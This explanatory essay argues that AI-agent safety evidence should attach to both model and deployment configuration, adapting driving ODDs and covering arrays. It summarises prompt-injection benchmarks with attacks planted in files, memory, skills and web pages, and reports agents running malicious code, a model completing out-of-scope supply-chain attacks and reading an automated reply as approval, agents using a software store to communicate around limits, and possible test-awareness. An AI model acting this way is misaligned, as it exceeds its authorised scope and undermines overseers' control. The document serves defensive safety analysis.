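In its guide, OpenAI asks companies to test capabilities alone and in combination, and to review an agent again whenever its tools, data, autonomy or environment change in a way that could alter its impact. Each customer can see its whole configuration and could test it in its own staged rollout, but most customers have too few sessions to learn much about rare failures. Suppose 1,000 customers each run a different configuration 300 times without a failure. Each can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Their combined 300,000 sessions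 would support a limit of 0.001% if the configurations were alike in every way that affects safety, but to know that, somebody would have to state which differences matter.

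## Operational design domains: from automated driving to AI agents

Engineers who build automated vehicles already write down which differences between settings matter. An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions under which designers intend an automated system to operate and for which their safety claims hold. The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the six levels of driving automation. An ODD can restrict places, times of day, weather, traffic and road features. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless lorry carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD is limited to daytime operation within the port and on the roads along that route.

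### What a driving level leaves out

| Level | Who drives | Who responds if the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person | The person |
| 1 | A person, with continuous help with either steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | A person, with continuous help with both | The person |
| 3 | The system, within its ODD | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | The system, within its ODD | The system, which brings the vehicle to a safe state |
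| 5 | The system, wherever a typical driver could drive | The system |

A higher level doesn't imply a more capable system. Level 4 shuttles have carried passengers around airports for decades, on fixed courses with barriers to keep everything else out. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder job. SAE International therefore says that describing a Level 1 to Level 4 system accurately requires both its level and its ODD. The two email assistants at autonomy level 4 differed for much the same reason.

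A level also reflects what the designers intended rather than what happens on the road. If someone using a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and that person is still officially responsible for taking over. Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may have Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 valet parking. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be a mistake, much like calling a model safe without specifying its harness.

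### Noticing the boundary and falling back

A vehicle can still leave its ODD after developers have defined it. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, they may have to narrow them.

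Standards bodies have mostly worked on how to describe an ODD. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) sets requirements for a hierarchy of operating conditions and for a format that uses the hierarchy to define an ODD. ASAM, which works on a shared ODD format, gives the example of a motorway system limited to dry, four-lane divided roads. Detecting the boundary of an ODD is a separate task, and an earlier draft of the ISO standard, *Road Vehicles* (2022), excluded requirements for monitoring the operating conditions.

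The boundary of an ODD can be fuzzy even on a road. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane markings. If the markings fade briefly, the feature continues by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead, which doesn't necessarily count as leaving the ODD. If they stay faded for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

At Level 4, the vehicle can't rely on a person to respond. Near the end of the motorway, it may alert the person in the driver's seat, but if that person is asleep, it stops safely by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights. It can do this only if enough of the system still works, so SAE International treats a complete failure separately, with simpler measures such as stopping in the lane.

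### One change or a new combination?

In 2020, Waymo became the first company to offer driverless taxi rides, within limited areas. An operator that starts this way can expand by adding cities, road types or weather conditions. A single addition may allow several new combinations of city, road and weather.

Suppose a taxi operator's ODD covers three cities, only city streets, and both dry weather and rain. That makes 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 combinations. Adding freeways to the list of roads raises the total to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. The six new combinations include freeways in the rain, where the taxis may never have driven. The operator could instead add only dry freeways in one city, which is a single new combination, and gather evidence there before expanding further.

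SAE International's definition of an ODD supports treating an expansion as a new combination. A feature has only one ODD, however many variables that ODD contains, and it works as designed only when all of them meet their criteria together. Widening one variable therefore creates a new ODD, even though the automation level stays at 4. But SAE International provides a shared vocabulary and does not require retesting, so an operator can use the terms correctly and still assume that experience with rain in the city carries over to the freeway.

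Crash statistics can also hide a bad expansion. Here are some invented rates per million miles.

| | Human drivers | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| **City streets** | 4 crashes | 3 crashes |
| **Freeways** | 1 crash | 2 crashes |

While the taxis use only city streets, they crash 3 times per million miles, compared with 4 for people. After the expansion, half their miles are on freeways, and their overall rate falls to 2.5. The operator could report this as an improvement, even though its taxis crash twice per million freeway miles, compared with once for people. People driving the same mix of roads would also have 2.5 crashes per million miles, so the taxis' original advantage has disappeared. A fair comparison has to match the driving conditions, and if freeways and rain interact, it also has to match how often they occur together.

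### Finding the boundary from data

A list of permitted values for each condition can't exclude freeways in the rain while allowing freeways and rain separately, because that takes a rule mentioning both. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the range of each condition from the ways conditions affect one another, such as how a safe landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. They consider some ranges fairly obvious but many of the connections "almost impossible to define beforehand". The rules of a capability hypergraph are hard to write for the same reason.

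Their alternative is to draw the boundary around recorded conditions that someone has already classed as inside the ODD. Each recorded case gives a new situation a score between 0 and 1, which falls as the situation becomes less similar to that case. The method combines the scores like this:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

If three recorded cases give a new situation scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its combined score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73. With a threshold of 0.7, the situation is inside the domain. If people know that a situation belongs outside, the software reduces the reach of nearby cases until its score falls below the threshold.

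This can leave freeways in the rain outside the boundary even when the data contain plenty of both. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial benchmarks and one aviation case, not on language-model agents. The method also assumes that similar conditions have similar consequences. That assumption is reasonable for small changes in visibility, but adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse what an agent should do.

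### Proposals for AI systems

Khlaaf proposed extending ODDs to AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, and that no other safety field would attempt it. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. A company should likewise assess an AI system separately for each application.

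The proposed taxonomy has five categories: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm or attacks can arise, legally protected characteristics such as disability, and assets such as data and money. The assessor must also specify what a human in the loop is there to do. The nine possible roles include correcting the system and being a "warm body". That distinction would help the email company, because an approver who accepts everything adds little protection. The baseline categories don't include memory age or run length, though Khlaaf encourages users to add their own. The position paper reports no experiment and leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each harm.

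Tuan and Sanyal (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. Their "agent operational envelope" specifies an agent's permitted actions, subject areas and level of autonomy, the safety properties it must always satisfy, and the regulations that apply. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a financial company. It may flag a transaction, file a report or refer a case to a person, but it may not approve a loan. It must also never tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them.

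An agent stays within the envelope if every step meets all of these conditions. But a sequence of permitted steps can still be harmful, as when the email assistant reads a contract and then sends it to a stranger. The envelope would exclude this only if a safety property prohibited it and the system tracked what the assistant had already read.

The procedure for generating tests has a similar gap, because it covers regulations, business measures and permitted actions one at a time and doesn't require tests of pairs. Each regulation gets at least one test of following it and one of detecting a violation, with extra cases just above and below any numerical threshold. Each permitted action gets tests with attacks and attempted rule-breaking. A test written for one action may happen to involve another, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

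An agent that passes gets a "trust certificate", which ties the results to a specific version of the agent and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. An autonomy certificate covers only how much the agent involves its user.

Tuan and Sanyal tested part of this system in a pilot that generated 1,800 test scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, and compared them with 125 regulatory requirements. Scenarios built from a structured description of each industry and its rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around imagined types of user. The advantage over simply prompting a model, with or without retrieved documents, wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pilot measured the quality of the tests, not whether certified agents cause less harm. A method that misses about half the written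 requirements will probably also miss many unwritten ones.

Tuan and Sanyal report a case that shows why narrow conditions matter. An agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank ran in shadow mode, working alongside the normal process without making the decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A domain described only as "customer screening" would have included those names without anyone noticing that they needed a separate test.

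Bensalem and colleagues build the ODD into the system that runs the agent. Their second layer of checks compares current conditions with the ODD, which covers the physical surroundings, available sensors, context such as the time of day, authorisation, and social rules such as privacy. Outside the ODD, the later guarantees no longer apply, and the system restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

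Bensalem and colleagues use three settings to describe how the agent's freedom can vary within the ODD: the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint. For instance, their care robot may use a dim corridor only below a set speed, so the rule includes an interaction between light and speed. If the developer replaces the model, the guarantees keep their structure, but someone has to estimate their probabilities again from new runs. The architecture remains untested, and extending it to several agents would require another layer that traces each instruction back to a person authorized to give it.

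*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the operating conditions into the safety claim. One sample claim is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only input from internal sources. A stronger version adds that the system will detect when it leaves its tested limits and then stop, reduce what it does or hand over to a person. The paper illustrates its approach with a government system for evaluating tenders. This example shows how to construct such an argument, but it isn't a controlled test of whether the argument prevents harm. Of the 112 studies the paper reviewed, at most 10% connected safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, so most of them give little guidance on how to notice that a claim has stopped applying.

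### An ODD for the email assistant

The company could combine these ideas in a short document. The limits below are invented, and it would have to test them.

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the harness checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Model and harness** | The tested versions | Compares version numbers at the start of each run |
| **Tools** | Search, label, archive, draft and send; no deleting, web access or running code | Provides no other tools |
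| **Data** | One mailbox of up to 20,000 messages, and current client contracts | Limits access and counts messages |
| **Memory** | Notes up to 30 days old, each with a recorded source | Refuses to load any others |
| **Run length** | Two hours or one context compaction, whichever comes first | Uses a timer and a counter |
| **Other agents** | Listed suppliers' agents, for meeting times only | Accepts only dates and times in a fixed format |
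| **Required safeguards** | Ten-minute hold on outgoing mail, a working checker, and standing rules restored after compaction | Blocks sending if any safeguard is off |

Each row limits one condition, so the document also needs rules for combinations:

- If the assistant has loaded a note that came from a stranger, a person must approve every message it sends.
- If it has read both a contract and a stranger's message, it can't send mail outside the company without approval.
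- If it is running overnight, it may load only notes that staff have reviewed.

The first two rules could use the trust and secrecy labels described earlier. The third rests on a guess that old notes and unsupervised runs are more dangerous together. A test that varied both could show that the rule is unnecessary or too weak.

The fallback would be to stop sending, keep unsent messages in the queue, withdraw the assistant's access to the mailbox and alert a member of staff. This has to work like a Level 4 fallback, because the person who would approve a message at 3 a.m. is probably asleep. It should also run outside the model, so that it doesn't depend on the assistant detecting its own confusion or manipulation. Stopping can do harm if a client is waiting for an urgent reply, so the company needs someone to read the queue in the morning.

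Widening a limit would create a new domain to test. If the company let the suppliers' agents discuss invoices, it would need to retest with 30-day-old notes, two-hour runs and permission to send, because the new domain would allow all of them at once.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Language has no boundary as clear as the edge of a freeway. The company may want its assistant to handle only "routine client correspondence", but a polite question about a contract can turn into a legal dispute within one paragraph. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions move away from those tested, which requires a way to measure that distance. They point out that two requests can look almost the same but differ greatly in meaning, and that there is not yet a suitable way to measure distance between the meanings that language models handle.

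The company could use a second model to decide whether each session is inside the domain. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sessions are outside it, and the second model catches 90% of those but also stops 5% of the others. It would catch 18, miss 2 and stop 49 sessions needlessly. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false, and staff might soon start ignoring them.

Attackers differ from hazards like rain because they can search for conditions the designer forgot, sending many versions of a message until one works. The company can't simply exclude malicious messages from the domain, because the assistant would have to recognise every attack to know whether it was inside. The company has to treat hostile mail as a normal operating condition and test the assistant with it. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from the world.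 An agent that reads strangers' mail needs both covered in the same document, because a successful attack on it can harm the company's clients.

A car doesn't usually change its own operating conditions, but an agent with access to its harness can switch off an approval or expand what a tool can do. OpenAI's agents used a software store as a message board. If an ODD had allowed software installation but prohibited contact between agents, they would have used the access it allowed to violate it. The limits and the program that checks them must therefore be stored where the agent can't change them.

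An agent's tools and models may change without the agent doing anything. Lee and colleagues note that companies often rely on another firm's model, which that firm may update outside their control or without notice. Comparing version numbers detects this only if the supplier changes the number. SAE International gives a similar example from driving, in which a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and requests a new path from a remote worker. The vehicle can detect the roadworks, but an email assistant may have no sign that a supplier has changed a search tool so that it now keeps every query. The company could run a fixed set of test requests each morning, which would catch some changes in behaviour but not a change in what the supplier stores.

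### Permissions are easier to enforce than weather

Defenders of the analogy can reply that operating conditions are much easier to enforce for agents than for cars. A car's operator can't stop the rain and has to detect it in time, but an agent's harness can withhold the tool for deleting mail, reject an address or end a run after two hours. Software can enforce most conditions in the sample ODD this way, without judging what any message means.

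Lee and colleagues distinguish safety claims that rely on outside controls, such as a list of approved tools or a block on internet access, from those that rely on the model's own tendencies, such as refusing a request. An inspector can examine a block and try to get round it, but a tendency may change with the wording of the request. A company that can choose should therefore make its ODD depend on outside controls, though this is harder for a car that has to share an open road.

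But software only enforces a permission as somebody defined it, which may not cover everything the permission makes possible. Blocking email wouldn't have stopped the Notion agent from leaking a client list through its web searches. Enforcing limits also doesn't show that they are safe. The harness can guarantee that the assistant never runs for more than two hours or loads a note more than 30 days old. To learn whether the assistant leaks contracts within those limits, the company still has to test it for two hours with month-old notes, hostile mail and permission to send.

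## Whether safety evidence should attach to the model or the configuration

If a safety result held for every configuration that used the same model, the email company could rely largely on its supplier's tests. The dispute is about how much of a result carries over when the harness, affordances, safeguards or environment change but the model stays the same.

### What developers and lawmakers assess now

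A system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a release, is usually named after a model. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) on the model without its production safeguards. But it tested how the model treats users under 18 with the protections for that group in place, and it simulated more than 54,000 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The card combines evidence about the model without safeguards with evidence about particular configurations.

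On 29 September 2026, 26 days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI added an appendix to it about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. In 2025, OpenAI had published a separate card for ChatGPT agent. A new configuration may therefore get its own card or an addition to the model's card.

Company safety frameworks also start from the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet definitions in California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk.

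The rule about integrations covers changes to the configuration, but it applies only after someone judges that the risk has increased. A team that didn't suspect that memory makes sending email more dangerous would have no reason to revise anything. Fixed assessment dates avoid that problem but can miss changes between them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older overview, lists the usual times for evaluation as during training, before deployment and after deployment, but a customer may add a tool at any time.

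The EU AI Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must show that the whole system meets the Act's requirements. They must have the system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change to the system's purpose. The email assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so giving it memory and permission to send mail probably wouldn't require a new assessment under either set of rules.

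Some of OpenAI's internal rules depend on both the model and its use. OpenAI requires its strictest security for any work with Astra or its specialised cyber models, and for all other cyber-related work. In September 2026, it proposed safety cases covering training, containment and monitoring. Containment and monitoring are part of the configuration, so a change to either could invalidate a safety case even if the model stayed the same.

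### Four harnesses and five models

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, July 2026) tested how much safety depends on the model and how much on the harness. It paired each of four harnesses with each of five models and gave all 20 configurations the same 328 cases, built from 76 office tasks. Each case placed an attack in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's memory or a tool service. A program then checked the records for signs of a specified harm, such as leaking data or deleting files.

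Each configuration ran every case once. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68%) were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe runs.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hermes** | 65% | 79% | 90% | 60% | 51% |
| **OpenClaw** | 66% | 83% | 77% | 58% | 46% |
| **Claude Code** | 66% | 79% | 77% | 62% | 46% |
| **Codex** | 66% | 81% | 90% | 66% | 51% |

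Every case contained an attack, and for some harms even a blocked attempt counted as unsafe, so these rates don't estimate everyday risk. Completing the task didn't indicate that a run was safe, since agents completed the user's task in 97% of the unsafe runs.

Qwen was the safest model in every harness. At most 51% of its runs were unsafe in any harness, compared with at least 58% for the next-safest model. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues also calculate an unsafe rate that excludes inconclusive runs and safe runs in which the agent may never have encountered the attack. By that measure, the models ranged from 60.2% to 90.7%, a spread of 30.5 percentage points, while the harnesses ranged from 73.2% to 78.8%, a spread of 5.6 points.

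About 93% of the variation among the table's 20 rates, measured as squared distances from their average, comes from differences between models. Another 2% comes from differences between harnesses, and the remaining 4% comes from particular pairings of model and harness and from chance.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safety depends on how the harness and model work together, partly because no harness was safest with every model. That result is weak evidence, because on the narrower rate OpenClaw was safest with three models and trailed Hermes by only about half a point with the other two. With one run per case, chance could easily produce gaps that small.

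DeepSeek provides better evidence that results depend on the harness. Its unsafe rate was 90% in Codex and 77% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 had exactly 218 unsafe runs in each, so the interaction between model and harness is about 13 points. A tester who used only one harness couldn't have known that GPT-5.5's result would carry over to the other and DeepSeek's wouldn't.

The experiment also provides little evidence about affordances, because all four harnesses had to support the same tasks and so gave the agents broadly similar affordances. The researchers also automated the responses to permission prompts, which removed any protection that a careful human approver might have added. Removing an agent's memory would be a much larger change than switching from Hermes to OpenClaw, because an agent without memory can't obey an instruction planted there, whichever model it uses.

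Where an attack arrives also seems to matter, but one of the study's figures is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Zhou and colleagues compared cases with the same task, attack method and intended harm but different attack locations. Within a configuration, the unsafe rates for different locations differed by 41 percentage points on average. But each rate came from a single run, so it could only be 0% or 100%. If every run had an independent 68% chance of being unsafe, two runs would have different outcomes 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 44%, of the time, so the average difference would be about 44 points by chance alone.

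Across the 20 configurations combined, agents were unsafe in 32% of runs when the attack was on a web page and in 73% when it was in an add-on skill. These figures come from five matched sets of cases that cover only two tasks, so the gap may not be typical.

### Whether a remedy carries over

Developers also need to know whether a fix that works in one configuration will work in another. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "functional counterfeits", programs that do the requested job correctly but also do something forbidden, such as sending the user's data elsewhere. An agent received an ordinary request, such as redacting a document, and found three similarly named programs that could do it, one of which was a counterfeit. The agent could read the code of all three before running one.

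In the original experiment, agents ran the counterfeit program in 27 of 60 trials when it was listed first and in none of 120 when it was listed second or third. All 27 failures came from agents that had looked at only one program. The researchers therefore told agents to compare all three, and failures with the counterfeit listed first fell to none in 60.

This remedy also worked fairly well in other harnesses. Agents using the same two models in eight harnesses ran the counterfeit in 69 of 192 trials when told to deliberate before choosing, and in 14 of 192 when told to compare every program. These totals combine all eight harnesses, so the remedy may have worked much less well in some of them.

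The remedy did not carry over well between releases of a model. MiniMax M2.5 ran the counterfeit in 17 of 18 trials under either instruction. Its successor, M3, did so four times when told to deliberate and in none of 18 trials when told to compare. A developer who tested the remedy only on M3 and assumed it also worked on M2.5 would have been wrong.

The benefit also disappeared on two new kinds of task, editing a configuration file and making small versions of images. Agents failed in 26 of 60 trials when told to deliberate and in 25 of 60 when told to compare.

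Seven models never ran the counterfeit program in 75 trials each when they could choose among three programs. When Xu and colleagues then gave them only the counterfeit, they ran it in 55 of 175 trials (31%), ranging from 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14 of 25 for Kimi K3. The model and harness stayed the same, so a safety certificate that named only those two would have given false reassurance. It would also have to specify the environment, including whether a safe alternative was available.

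### The same test with a newer model

The AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much can change when a developer replaces only the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the institute tested Astra in a simulation before its release, with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. The simulated targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

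A company that had tested GPT-5.5 in these conditions could therefore have introduced a new kind of failure by upgrading the model, without granting any new affordance. Reassessment rules have to count a model update as a change to the configuration.

The other conditions still affect how to interpret Astra's rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human approver might have refused. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so adding a human approver might have helped with Astra but not with the other two. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. AISI warns that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

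In OpenAI's test with tempting targets, described earlier, the models ranked in the opposite order. The two tests involved different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the reversal. But OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope evidently doesn't hold in every setting. A company choosing between the models would need to know which test was more like its own use.

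### The cost objection

If neither the model nor the harness is enough to predict safety, it makes sense to test configurations, but there are soon too many to test them all. Ten settings that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations.

Some agent tests are also expensive. In December 2026, AISI described a test in which agents tried to take control of a simulated company's network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 150 runs of each of the 1,024 configurations would cost about $26 million, and the next model release could make much of the evidence out of date. Testing the email assistant would cost far less, but each new setting would still double the number of configurations.

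Testers can reduce the work by testing the most permissive configuration, grouping similar configurations, or choosing a small set of tests that together cover every small combination of settings.

### Testing the most permissive configuration

A tester could switch on every affordance, switch off every safeguard and test the model in that configuration. If adding affordances could only reduce safety, as in the capability hypergraph, a model that was safe in this configuration would also be safe in every more restricted one. AISI does part of this when it disables classifiers to measure a model's underlying ability.

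The inference fails when an affordance protects against harm, as memory does when it holds a standing rule. The worst configuration may also be an intermediate one. In Workerville, agents with a risky user and risky fellow agents disclosed less protected information when their memory was risky too. A tester who tried only the combination with all three risks would have underestimated the danger.

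It is also hard to know whether a test is as permissive as possible. AISI notes that better scaffolding (software that helps the model work through a task), a larger budget or human guidance could improve results in its network test. Permissive tests can put outsiders at risk, as AISI's did in July.

If the model fails in the permissive configuration, the tester still doesn't know whether it would fail in the planned one. Astra completed such an attack at a rate of 29.2% with classifiers off, but that doesn't show how often it would do so with them on. This method therefore works best when a developer expects the model to pass, since a failure means testing more restricted versions anyway.

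### Grouping similar configurations

Testers could instead group similar configurations and test one from each group, but it is hard to know which are similar, and a grouping based on one model may be wrong for another. In the results from Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek's unsafe rate was about 90% in Hermes and Codex and about 77% in OpenClaw and Claude Code, which suggests two groups. But MiniMax's rate in Hermes was closer to its rate in Claude Code than to its rate in Codex, and for GPT-5.5 all four harnesses could form one group.

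A company that treats several configurations as equivalent can check this by testing a second one, preferably the one it thinks most likely to differ. For example, it could run a few hundred cases in two versions of its harness and stop treating them as equivalent if the results differ by more than chance would explain.

Some configurations don't need testing for a particular harm because they can't cause it. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to reduce a large set of possible attacks, each combining a harm, a method of attack and an environment. For each pair of harm and method, its software samples ten environments, discards any that lack the resources or actions the attack needs, and removes near-duplicates. A developer could apply the same filter to affordances, for instance by skipping leak tests when the agent has no way to send data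 out. But the developer would have to list every way the agent could send data out, and might overlook one, such as the web search tool in the Notion agent.

Sampling also gives no guarantee that a particular harm and environment will appear together.

### Covering every small combination

Software engineers can test every pair of settings with a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. Ten on-or-off settings form 45 pairs, each with four combinations (both on, both off, and each on without the other). Six tests are enough to cover all 180 combinations.

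| Test | Settings switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

In this design, each setting is on in exactly three of tests 2 to 6, and no two settings are on in the same three. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, one for each setting. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Each is also on in a test where the other is off, because their sets of three differ. Both are off in test 1.

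This design needs far fewer tests, but its six tests can still miss a dangerous combination of three settings. Suppose A lets the email assistant read strangers' mail, F gives it memory and J lets it send mail. Each pair of these settings is on together in some test, but no test has all three on, so the tester would never see a stranger's instruction go into memory and later trigger an email. The six tests never switch on all three settings together for 30 of the 120 possible triples. Twelve tests can cover every combination of values for any three settings.

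Safeguards can also hide a failure. Test 2 is the only test with both A and F on, and it also has B on. If B is a program that checks outgoing mail, it might block a harmful message that would get through with B off. The tester should record what the assistant attempted as well as what it achieved, and add tests with important safeguards switched off.

Each test also has to be run many times because agents don't fail every time. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, so six tests would take 1,794 runs. If test 2 failed, the tester would still have to find out which of its six settings were responsible.

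### What software faults suggest

Whether covering pairs or triples is enough depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger faults in several kinds of ordinary software. The table gives the share of faults that the stated number of conditions or fewer could trigger in combination.

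| | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical devices** | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| **Web browser** | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| **Web server** | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| **NASA database** | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

None of the faults needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Testing every pair of conditions could have triggered 70% to 97% of the faults, and testing every triple could have triggered 89% to 99%. If dangerous combinations in agents followed a similar pattern, testing a few dozen well-chosen configurations would reveal most of them.

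There is some reason to expect a similar pattern. A harness is software and can have ordinary software faults, such as a permission check that fails after a restart. The lethal trifecta, the best-known dangerous combination of an agent's powers, involves three of them. In the table of harnesses and models, the separate effects of harness and model account for nearly 96% of the variation, though two factors can't show how common interactions among five would be.

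But a software fault usually appears whenever its conditions are present, whereas an agent may fail in one run out of a hundred. Some of the conditions that affect an agent, including the wording of a message and the contents of its notes, can't simply be switched on or off. Attackers can search for the rare combinations that a covering array leaves out. The fault data also come from problems that people had already found and understood, so they may understate how common complicated faults are.

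The same table would be hard to produce for agents. For example, only one of the five conditions behind the Hugging Face breach was clearly necessary. Researchers could rerun a set of known agent failures, removing one condition at a time, and measure how far the failure rate fell. They would then need to count the conditions that made a large difference, since few would be strictly necessary.

### Attaching evidence to both

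Safety evidence attached only to a model is easy to reuse and easy for customers to find. Zhou and colleagues found large differences between models, so this evidence is useful for choosing one. But the email company can't use it to predict what will happen when its assistant has month-old notes and permission to send, and DeepSeek's results show that even switching harnesses can matter.

Evidence attached only to a configuration answers the company's question directly. Under a strict version of this rule, though, the evidence would no longer apply after any small update, and nobody could use earlier test results for the same model. The company would also have too few runs of each configuration to detect rare failures.

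Safety evidence can attach to both, with a shared record for the model and a separate record for each configuration. For prompt injection, the model's record would include the failure rate per attack. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its automated tests, a failure rate of 0.21%. If that rate held elsewhere and attacks were independent, an assistant would have about a 2% chance of obeying at least one of 10 attacks and about an 88% chance of obeying at least one of 1,000. The configuration determines how many attacks the assistant meets and whether obeying one produces an odd draft or sends a contract to a stranger.

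The two records also let the company decide what to retest after a change.

| Change | Evidence that may carry over | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model release | Blocks that software enforces, such as a missing tool | The model's general tests and every high-risk configuration |
| New harness version | The model's general results, cautiously | A sample of cases in both versions, and all of them if the results differ |
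| New affordance, or a safeguard removed | The model's general results | The whole configuration, with its current memory |
| New kind of work | Limits on what the agent can reach | The new tasks, including cases with no safe option |
| No deliberate change | Most of it, for a limited time | A fixed set of requests at regular intervals |

The table includes the last row because memory grows and users change how they work. An operational design domain would help with the other rows by stating which conditions the evidence covers.

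Both records can still be incomplete or out of date, because the supplier may not know what tools its customers add and a customer may not hear about changes to the model. The customer can guard against unannounced changes by using a dated release of the model. Xu and colleagues note that some of the model names they used were aliases, which refer to whatever version the supplier is running at the time. A customer that records only an alias can't be sure later which model it tested.
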